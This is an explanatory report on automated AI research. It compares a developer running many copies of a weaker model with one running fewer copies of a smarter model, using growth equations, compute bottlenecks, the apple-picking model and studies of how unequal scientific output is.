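# Fewer, smarter AI researchers or many weaker ones: which makes faster progress in automated research?

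## What is being compared, and what sets the number of copies?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that improves AI systems. At the leading companies, research scientists and research engineers do most of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the tasks by these two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The division is rough, since many people do some of both.

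An automated researcher is one running instance of an AI model that does either sort of work. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can load the same file onto as many chips as it has. Each running instance is called a copy. All copies of a model share the same weights, and so the same skills and blind spots, but each has its own task and notes. Starting another copy takes minutes if chips are available, whereas hiring another excellent human researcher can take a year.

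A developer's chips therefore determine how many copies of its model can work at once, and the model's ability determines how good each copy is. Suppose one company has fewer chips and a more capable model, while a rival has more chips and runs many more copies of a weaker model. Which company makes faster progress?

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed much of their AI research to their models, but not all of it. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, though no part ran fully autonomously. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 agents, meaning copies that act over many steps and use tools, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. According to a company figure reported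 by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. All these figures measure activity and come from the companies themselves. The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders know more about how much of the research involves agents than about how much faster it goes.

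### More copies, faster copies, better copies

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can get more research thinking by running more copies of an AI model, running each copy faster, or running a better model. Speed is how much thinking a copy does in an hour. Quality is how good a copy is at research, apart from its speed and the number of copies running.

Suppose, for example, that a training run keeps failing to improve after its first week. A thousand copies can try a thousand different settings overnight. One very fast copy can finish in an hour a chain of reasoning that would take a slower copy all day, which helps when every step depends on the one before. A better copy might look at the same logs and conclude that the problem is in the data rather than the settings.

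The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the older form of this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished speed superintelligence (a mind like a human's but much faster), collective superintelligence (many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing one) and quality superintelligence (a mind about as fast as a human's but vastly smarter). Bostrom was describing systems far beyond any human, but the distinction applies equally well to automated researchers of ordinary ability. This report focuses mainly on the trade-off between number and quality.

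Part of quality is research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. It belongs mostly to the scientist's side of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's internal data, says people still have better taste and judgement than Claude, for example in knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

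Anthropic argues in its essay that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. On this view, large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how soon the results come back. This is close to the argument for running many copies. But Anthropic also allows that more compute and data may not produce the judgement that separates great researchers from competent ones, and a laboratory that runs a thousand experiments on the wrong problem makes little progress. Anthropic bases the incremental view on its reading of the field's history and does not test it.

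### The number of copies

The arithmetic of copies is short. Inference compute is the computing power that a developer spends on running models, and so on the copies' thinking. If *C* stands for inference compute and *c* for the compute that one copy uses, the number of copies *N* is

*N* = *C* / *c*.

*c* is the number of operations the model needs to produce one token (a fragment of text, somewhat shorter than a word) multiplied by the number of tokens the copy produces each second. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) it uses. A hypothetical model that uses 200 billion parameters would therefore need about 400 billion operations per token. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, it would need 20 trillion operations a second. A developer with two million trillion operations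 a second available for inference could run 100,000 copies.

Doubling the size of the model cuts the number of copies to 50,000. Doubling the speed of each copy does the same in principle, but in practice it cuts the number further, because chips work less efficiently when they must generate each copy's output quickly than when they process a large batch together. Number and speed therefore compete for the same inference compute, while quality competes with them only when the better model takes more compute to run.

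In one project that Anthropic describes, parallel Claude agents proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety and shared their findings. They used roughly $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours, or a little over $22 per agent-hour. Laboratories' spending on agents is rising fast. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher there spent close to nothing a day on agents in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August.

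The formula leaves out idle time and the limits of human attention. A copy waiting for an experiment to finish uses almost no inference compute, so *c* has to be an average over busy and idle hours. For now, human attention may also run out before chips do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As long as someone has to check the output, a developer may have chips for more copies than it can use. The comparison between many copies and good ones matters most once people are involved so little that compute becomes the limit. Better copies may bring that point closer if their work needs less checking.

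### Three demands on the same chips

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking, because most ideas about how to train a model can only be tested in a training run. Experiment compute is the computing power used for the runs and tests that the researchers order. Training the next model also takes compute, and for a leading system it can occupy a large part of a company's chips for months.

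Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats these last two demands as the main obstacles to very fast automated research. Forethought predicts that, soon after AI can do every task in AI research, a developer will be able to run orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. A fixed stock of chips would still limit how many experiments the automated researchers could run in parallel, and each new generation of model could still take months to train. Forethought expects both bottlenecks to slow progress, but thinks workarounds are plausible because better algorithms have previously reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

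A developer short of compute can therefore run fewer copies and fewer experiments, and has less compute for training the next model. It can move chips from one use to another, but running more copies leaves fewer chips for experiments or training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures outsiders could use to follow the pace of development, along with the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of agents.

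### Two ways to have a smarter model

The obvious way to get a smarter model is to train a larger one. Larger models tend to be more capable, and they need more operations for every token, so *c* rises and *N* falls. Letting a model of the same size think for longer at each step has a similar effect on the bill. (A developer can win back some copies by distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the larger one's outputs.)

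The other way is to find better algorithms or training methods, which doesn't necessarily increase the compute needed to run each copy. Two models of the same size that take the same compute to run can differ greatly in ability if one had better data or a better training procedure. Researchers measure these gains in effective compute, which is the training compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result. If a new method reaches a given score with a third of the compute, a training run that uses it has three times the effective compute of an equally large run without it.

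Forethought settled on a rough estimate that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles every six months. It drew on estimates of eight months for training and about four months for running. The six-month figure is uncertain because the training estimate leaves out improvements that developers add after the main training run, while the running estimate is based on prices and so includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. If the figure is right, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could double the number of equally capable copies it runs every six months.

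A company could also use the same gains to improve quality. Forethought describes the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, two early OpenAI models, as mostly using better methods to make a model cheaper, when a company might instead have kept the cost the same and made the model more capable. So a single company faces the choice between more copies and better ones each time its researchers find an improvement, and the same choice comes up when comparing companies with different numbers of chips.

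### Developers S and M

The running example is two invented companies, Developer S and Developer M. S has the smarter model, and M has five times as much compute. Each copy of S's model takes twice as much compute to run as a copy of M's. If both companies use the same share of their compute for inference and run their copies at the same speed, M has 5 × 2 = 10 copies for every one of S's.

| Relative amounts | Developer S | Developer M |
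|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1 | 5 |
| Compute to run one copy | 2 | 1 |
| Number of copies | 1 | 10 |
| Experiment compute in all | 1 | 5 |
| Experiment compute per copy | 1 | 0.5 |

M's lead in copies is twice its lead in experiments, so each of M's researchers has half as much experiment compute as each of S's (bottom row). M's extra copies will spend more of their time waiting for compute or have to run smaller tests.

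The ten-to-one ratio also depends on where S's advantage comes from. Each copy of S's model takes twice as much compute to run as a copy of M's, so at least some of the advantage must come from a larger model or longer thinking. If S's whole lead came from better training, a copy could take the same compute as one of M's, and the ratio would fall to five to one. S could also reach five to one by doubling the share of its compute that goes to inference, but that would leave less for its experiments or its next training run.

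S could have the smarter model with only a fifth of M's chips, but it would have to make up for having less compute. If it also has a fifth of M's training compute, it needs methods five times as efficient just to match M's effective compute. If efficiency doubles every six months, that requires a large lead in algorithms, about fourteen months. S could make up the difference more quickly by putting a larger share of its chips into one training run, or by using a technique that M lacks. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning or prompting, were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. That held only in particular domains, but research is the domain that S would care about.

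Many developers are in something like S's position. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and companies everywhere compete for a limited supply of chips and of electricity to run them. These limits directly reduce a developer's compute. They affect the quality of its ideas only indirectly, since a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas and learns less from experience. If ten weaker copies reliably beat one better copy, whoever controls the supply of chips has strong control over the pace of AI research. Otherwise, a developer with few chips can keep up by using good methods, which are much harder than chips to stop at a border. Anthropic, at least, guards against that possibility. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

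## Why do extra copies of the same researcher add less and less?

Developer M runs ten copies for every one that Developer S runs. Even if the two models were equally good, M would not make progress ten times as fast, because its copies duplicate one another's work, wait for steps that can only happen in order, and compete for the same experiments. There may also be improvements that a weaker model would never find. That would matter much more, because adding copies would not help at all.

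### Duplicated work

Suppose there are a hundred equally promising experiments, and each copy picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. On average, ten copies will try about 9.6 different experiments. A hundred copies will try about 63, and the other 37 copies will repeat one of those. A thousand copies will try nearly all hundred, with about 900 repeats. A shared list of who is doing what would prevent these repeats, but real research has no complete list of good ideas to divide up, and two copies can reach the same result by following different plans.

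Economists usually put all such losses into a single number. The standard equation comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ.

*A* is the level of technology, for example the efficiency of AI algorithms, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. *I* is the amount of research at a given moment, for example the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The parallel exponent λ is the power to which *I* is raised. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes to duplication and the difficulty of coordinating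 people.

Both β and λ produce diminishing returns, but only λ concerns the size of the team. Every team advancing from one level of technology to another faces the same increasingly difficult ideas. For a team of constant size, the equation implies that the advance takes time proportional to 1/*I*^λ, whatever β is. The table applies this to larger teams.

| Number of copies multiplied by | Pace if λ = 0.39 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 1 |
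|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 times | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 6 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 15 times | 178 times | 1,000 times |

If λ is 0.39, a project that takes one fleet ten months would take a fleet ten times as large about four months. If λ is 0.75, the larger fleet would need less than two months.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil and colleagues followed from 2013 to 2024. They compared how much less computing it needed over time to play equally well with the number of tests its developers ran each day. Their estimate of λ has a standard error of about 0.08, making it the most precise of their estimates. But because they measured input by the volume of automated testing, it is closer to the return on extra experiments than to the return on extra researchers. Developers may also run more tests when progress looks likely,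 and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 for the productivity of the whole US economy, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the data can't rule out zero. The estimate is imprecise because the number of researchers and the level of productivity both grew steadily between 1948 and 2014, which makes it possible to estimate the ratio of λ to β fairly well but gives very little information about either one alone. They calculate that the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for distinguishing λ from β. For four other kinds of software, their central estimates run from 1.26 to 2.14, with very wide ranges, such as 0.29 to 6.0 for computer vision. Each of these estimates started from a prior centred on 1 and used a single figure for progress over the whole period.

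*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled estimates from the economics literature. Erdil and colleagues read the result as fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ to ¾ in its projections. A λ somewhat below 1 is a reasonable guess on this evidence, but none of these figures comes from measuring copies of an AI model.

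If M's copies were as good as S's, having ten times as many would make M between 2.5 and 5.6 times as fast as S at the two lower values of λ in the table. With a lower λ, a developer needs more copies to reach a given speed, but can still reach it with enough of them. To go ten times as fast, a developer would need about 22 times as many copies if λ were 0.75, and about 360 times as many if it were 0.39.

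### Steps that must happen in order

If λ is constant and a thousand times as many copies make progress fifteen times as fast, then another thousandfold increase makes it fifteen times faster again, and so on without limit. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. Trammell gives the example of a project to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the project, the factory's productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, because someone has to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

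On this view, a project can use only so much research effort at any given time. That limit rises with what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, and software for running teams of AI agents. Effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb, so extra copies add nothing once the limit is reached.

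*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a milder version of the idea, acknowledging Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would take on the most easily divided tasks first, so each new batch of copies would get work that is harder to divide than the previous batch's. λ would therefore fall gradually as the population grew.

One source of the ceiling is serial depth, the number of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose an improvement takes five rounds of experiments, and each round is a four-day training run whose design depends on the previous result. The work takes at least twenty days, whether there are ten copies or ten million. A developer could avoid the wait by running every plausible sequence at once, but with ten options at each round, there would be 100,000 sequences to run. A better researcher might choose well enough to finish in three rounds, or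 twelve days.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took the chipmaker Intel as evidence that serial depth matters. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and could, with difficulty, have doubled its research staff to try to release new chips twice as fast, but it did not. Yudkowsky inferred that the company expected most of its future gains from discoveries that could only be made after current ones. The inference is loose because Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, as Carl Shulman noted on reading a draft.

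The other source of the ceiling is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate much better than people, since new copies can start with the same weights and notes, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The switch from human to automated researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, but Trammell expects this to be a one-time jump. After that, raising it further is a research problem like any other.

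Identical copies also share their blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. A developer might be able to fix this by training copies to differ, since a neural network is far easier to alter than a human brain. Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually be more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

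The ceiling's long-run effect depends on how fast improvements in parallelization technology raise it. Trammell considers the case where AI systems do all AI research, so better algorithms let a developer run more researchers, who find still better algorithms. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling never matters and the standard predictions hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, progress can still accelerate without limit, but it takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

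Trammell does not estimate where the ceiling is. The factory example makes it hard to deny that one exists over ten minutes, but the relevant period for a laboratory is months, and over that time the limit might be a thousand copies or a billion. To narrow this down, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem.

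If the ceiling is low enough that even S's fleet reaches it, M's extra copies add nothing to any one project, though M could spread them over more projects. On a single hard problem, S would be ahead because a better copy can do more in the same number of steps.

### Competition for experiments

M has ten times as many copies as S but only five times as much experiment compute, so each copy has half as much. How much this slows M's progress depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers can sometimes work out that an experiment will fail, or design a small one that answers the same question as a large one, but most ideas about training still have to be tried.

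Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a cost-minimizing firm will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits what the firm can produce. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

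The usual formula, with equal weight on thinking *L* and experiments *E*, is

*F* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*F* is the effective research effort. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of thinking and experiments, then increases only its thinking a hundredfold. With σ at 2, its research effort rises about thirtyfold. With σ at 1 (where the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *E*), it rises tenfold. With σ at 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of further thinking would take it past double. Adding copies therefore keeps raising research effort if thinking and experiments are substitutes, but soon adds very little if they are complements.

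Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, one per company per year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

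When they treated compute itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes thinking and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

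Each calculation starts from the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on it. If the input is compute, they bought more of it because it had become cheap, which is how firms treat substitutes. If the input is near-frontier experiments, its price rose faster than wages, because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The laboratories were then spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without it.

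Which answer is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or need experiments that grow with the largest models. The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result, which should not happen if the model is correct. They also treat all research labour as the same, so their figures cannot show whether better researchers need fewer experiments.

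More generally, critics of the bottleneck argument object that a model like this can make almost any starting point look like a limit. For a company with today's compute and a single slow researcher, the formula above, with σ at 0.5, implies that unlimited extra thinking could at most double progress. Yet real laboratories with the same compute and thousands of researchers surely progress far more than twice as fast. It would be a strange coincidence if extra thinking stopped being useful at exactly the level today's laboratories have reached.

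Growth since 2012 seems to support the critics of the compute bottleneck. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become so scarce that extra compute was nearly useless, but laboratories still pay heavily for both. A bottleneck remains possible, because the relevant input may be the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less since training runs have grown too. But this does not show that the limit is close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill wrote with Tom Cunningham of METR and seven other economists, lists experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming.

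If progress depended only on the number of experiments, scarce experiments would cut M's lead from 10:1 to 5:1 but would not put S ahead. To keep up, S would have to learn five times as much from each experiment, which better research judgement may or may not make possible.

### Improvements out of reach

So far, a large enough advantage in copies and chips could always make up for a weaker model, except where Trammell's ceiling applies. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a different kind of limit in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent to a robot picking apples beside a person. The robot is cheap and quick, but it can reach only the lower branches. Once it has cleared them, running it for longer or adding more robots yields no more apples.

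In the model, all possible improvements to an algorithm lie between 0 and 1 in order of difficulty. A person can eventually find any of them, but an agent can find only those below its reach, *h*. (Cunningham and Shetty write *h* as λ, which is unrelated to Jones's exponent.) The agent does not know where the improvements are, so it searches at random, and each unit of effort finds a constant fraction *r* of the reachable improvements that remain.

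From this it is easy to derive how much an agent finds on its own. Before it starts, the share it can reach is *h*. As its effort *x* increases, the part still to be found shrinks in proportion to its own size, so after effort *x* it is *h*e^(−*rx*). The share found is the difference:

*h*(1 − e^(−*rx*)).

This curve is nearly the same as the one for the hundred experiments that copies picked at random. It rises steeply, then flattens as searchers find more of what others have already found, and approaches *h* without passing it. Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans", even where one agent is as good as one human.

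The model also gives a rule for dividing money between agents and people. Suppose an agent has a reach of 0.6 and works through the easy improvements ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. The best plan is to spend on the agent until it has found about 93% of what it can reach, then pay people instead. At that point, another dollar yields the same improvement whether it is spent on the agent or on a person.

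Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples from software optimisation. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people contributed a new training method that cut the time by 21%. Two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1% each, using standard tricks such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program, it found about 20 that helped and made training about 11% faster, which Karpathy called real progress but not groundbreaking research. These examples fit the model but don't prove it, because agents that can find deep ideas, but only slowly, would produce the same results. The examples also all date from March 2026 or earlier, and *h* rises with each generation of models.

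### A weak fleet against a strong model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent with a person. Their formula can also compare two AIs, though they don't use it that way. Suppose M's model has a reach of 0.6, S's has a reach of 0.8, and each copy of either model searches at the same rate. M has ten copies for each of S's, so whenever S has put in search effort *rx*, M has put in ten times as much.

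| S's search effort (*rx*) | Share found by S | Share found by M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

M starts far ahead and has found nearly everything it can reach by the time S has found 0.31. M finds almost nothing more after that, and S overtakes it when 0.8(1 − e^(−*rx*)) = 0.6, which gives e^(−*rx*) = 1/4 and *rx* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. More copies would get M to 0.6 sooner but no further, so even with a thousand copies to S's one, M would still fall behind at the same point.

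How long M stays ahead depends on how fast S searches. If S's fleet needs a year to reach an *rx* of 1, M leads for about seventeen months, which is a long time in AI. The values 0.6 and 0.8 are also invented, and nobody has measured a real model's reach across AI research as a whole.

The result also rests on three assumptions, some safer than others. The least important is that the copies search independently and at random. M would reach 0.6 later if its copies duplicated more work than the formula allows, and sooner if they coordinated well, but it would not get past 0.6 either way.

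The assumption that old discoveries do not open up new ones matters more. A new design for AI models usually makes many new small adjustments possible, and a large, weak fleet is good at finding them. Cunningham and Shetty say that human discoveries open up new ones for agents in this way, and that their model leaves this out. If S published its hard discoveries, or if they leaked, M could exploit them faster than S could.

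Fixed reach is the most doubtful assumption over any long period. M could use its early discoveries to train a better model, which would raise its reach before S caught up. Cunningham and Shetty sketch a second version of their model in which each generation's reach depends on all the improvements found so far. In that version, agents can keep improving one another without human help as long as there are enough improvements just beyond their current reach. Otherwise they get stuck. In the example, M's seventeen months are worth little unless easy improvements lead to a better model, rather than only making the existing one cheaper.

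### Brain size and population

Yudkowsky compared the returns on better minds with the returns on more minds, using human evolution and human science as evidence. His argument about better minds starts with the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a larger brain had soon stopped being useful, each improvement in how the brain works should have made it smaller, because the same thinking would have taken less energy. Instead, the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better mental "algorithms" made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that the path to human intelligence did not require enormous increases in size.

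Yudkowsky illustrates the argument about numbers with a chess match. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the discussion. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. By Yudkowsky's count, the voters on a typical move had about ten thousand times as many synapses (connections between brain cells) as Kasparov did. He also thought that science had sped up far less than the number of scientists had grown.

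The comparison is suggestive, but both halves of it have serious weaknesses. Yudkowsky accepts that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably comes from how the brain works, not its size, and that the fourfold increase in brain size tells us very little about the rate of return. Humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees, and language lets them build on one another's knowledge, so some of the apparent return on better brains may come from the larger population. Brain size also explains little about differences among humans. John von Neumann, one of the most productive mathematicians of the last century, did not seem to need a brain even twice the usual size.

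The chess match is weaker evidence than it appears. Kasparov was reading the World Team's discussion forum during the game, which Yudkowsky says in a footnote "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". Most of the voters were not strong players, yet the team played far better than its best individual member, so having many players did help. Copies of an AI model would not have the voters' main handicap, because every copy would be as skilled as the best one.

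Adding scientists may also bring poor returns because ideas get harder to find. Science can then need ever more people to keep up the same pace even when each contributes fully, and Jones's equation captures that effect in β, not λ. Yudkowsky mostly blamed the poor returns on human institutions, which copies of a model need not inherit. The argument gives some reason to expect large gains from better minds, but little basis for comparing them with a well-organised fleet.

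### Can enough copies always catch up?

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always match a strong one, because a better researcher counts as more research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, there may be no such number, because the students might never find what Radford found.

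Tadepalli's own model is somewhere between the two. It divides AI research into tasks, all of which are necessary to some degree. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, raising efficiency is much like running more copies. People do the remaining tasks, which eventually limit total progress. With Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can replace another, an AI that can do 60% of the tasks could raise total research capacity to at most about ten times what people could do alone, however many copies ran. An AI that can do 80% could raise it to at most about 62 times.

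A higher share of tasks therefore raises the limit steeply, but a developer with a very capable model still needs enough copies to get near it. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability 80% of the time. Tadepalli also assumes that within any single task, enough adequate work can replace excellent work, so the students would catch up with Radford on any task they could do at all.

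The disagreement is about whether a weak copy's chance of finding a hard improvement is zero or just small. Suppose that each of M's copies can find the improvements between 0.6 and 0.8 after all, but at only 1% of the rate of each of S's copies. If M has ten copies for each of S's, its fleet finds them at a tenth of S's rate, and S takes the lead at an *rx* of about 1.54 instead of 1.39. If M has a hundred copies for each of S's, it finds the hard improvements as fast as S and the easy ones a hundred times as fast, so S never gets ahead. If the chance is exactly zero, M stays stuck at 0.6 even with a million copies for each of S's.

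## How much does human science depend on its best researchers?

Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford relies on an intuition about human researchers, who have been studied for a century. Scholars have counted how much each scientist publishes, tracked what happened to colleagues after leading scientists died or lost their posts, and followed gifted teenagers into their later careers. These studies help show whether adding ordinary researchers can make up for the loss of an excellent one, though some apply better than others to copies of an AI model.

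### How unequal is scientific output?

In a classic 1926 study, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists whose surnames began with A or B in ten years of *Chemical Abstracts*, and of physicists listed in a history of physics. The number of people with *n* publications was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

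In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor, found similarly lopsided output within individual laboratories and offered an explanation. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write well enough, learn from criticism, submit the paper and see the revisions through. Shockley supposed that a scientist's output depends on the product of these eight abilities. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of them would then publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

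If research works like this, small gains in quality can replace many copies. With eight skills that multiply, Developer S's model would need to be only a third better at each for one copy to produce as much as ten of Developer M's. But Shockley never measured the eight skills, and the result depends heavily on how many there are. The physicist Zener (1968) fitted the same data with a product of three factors, and with three, S's model would have to be more than twice as good at each.

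Zener also capped every factor, which limited how much anyone could produce. Zener (1970) added publication records for 1,539 clinical chemists and reported that the product of these capped factors fitted them, but two standard alternatives did not. One was the log-normal distribution, which arises when many factors multiply, and the other was the power law, under which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. A limit on human skills need not apply to an AI model, so these distributions are a poor guide to how far an automated researcher could surpass the best people.

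When skills multiply, one weak skill also limits a whole fleet of identical copies. A human team can pair someone good at picking problems with someone good at finishing papers, so that each makes up for the other's weakness. But ten copies of M's model all have the same weak skill, however they divide the work.

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) made a much larger count than Lotka's, covering 490,185 researchers in 54 fields who had published in one of their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. Among 25,006 authors in agriculture, 460 had ten or more papers, while a bell curve would predict about 35. A power law fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 fields.

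A bell curve was unlikely to fit O'Boyle and Aguinis's data, because they included only people with at least one paper in the chosen journals and left out everyone who tried and failed. A bell curve with the mean and spread of the agriculture data would give more than a fifth of the researchers fewer than zero papers. Beck, Beatty and Sackett argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme skew may have come from the choice of measures, and set out seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can draw conclusions from its distribution. Even if output is very skewed, the exact shape of the distribution is uncertain. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an informal research review by 80,000 Hours, concludes that power laws and log-normal distributions are hard to tell apart statistically.

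The inequality is also less extreme than it sounds. The 460 leading authors in agriculture were just under 2% of all authors in the field. Given the mean and spread, their share of all authorships must be between 10% and 23%, so the other 98% had more than three quarters.

A bigger problem with counting papers is that ten people with one paper each score the same as one person with ten, so by this measure enough ordinary researchers can always replace an excellent one. Paper counts therefore can't show whether some discoveries are beyond ordinary researchers altogether. Answering that requires looking at what people found.

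### Whose work do other scientists use?

José Ortega y Gasset, a Spanish philosopher, wrote in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. He argued that science splits into such narrow tasks that someone of modest ability can do one well and contribute to the whole. If he is right, this favours using many weaker AI researchers.

The Ortega hypothesis holds that great scientific advances depend on the work of many ordinary scientists. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in 1972 by looking at whose work physicists cited. If the hypothesis were right, the papers that mattered should have cited many ordinary scientists, but most of the citations went to a small and eminent group. The Coles suggested that science might progress just as fast with far fewer scientists.

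Citations are too incomplete a record of who contributed to support that conclusion. Physicists rarely cite the technician who got a detector working, or the colleague whose failed experiment saved them a year, and they stop citing results that have become common knowledge. Many copies of a weak model would be well suited to work that citation counts miss nearly all of, such as checking results, building tools and ruling out ideas that don't work.

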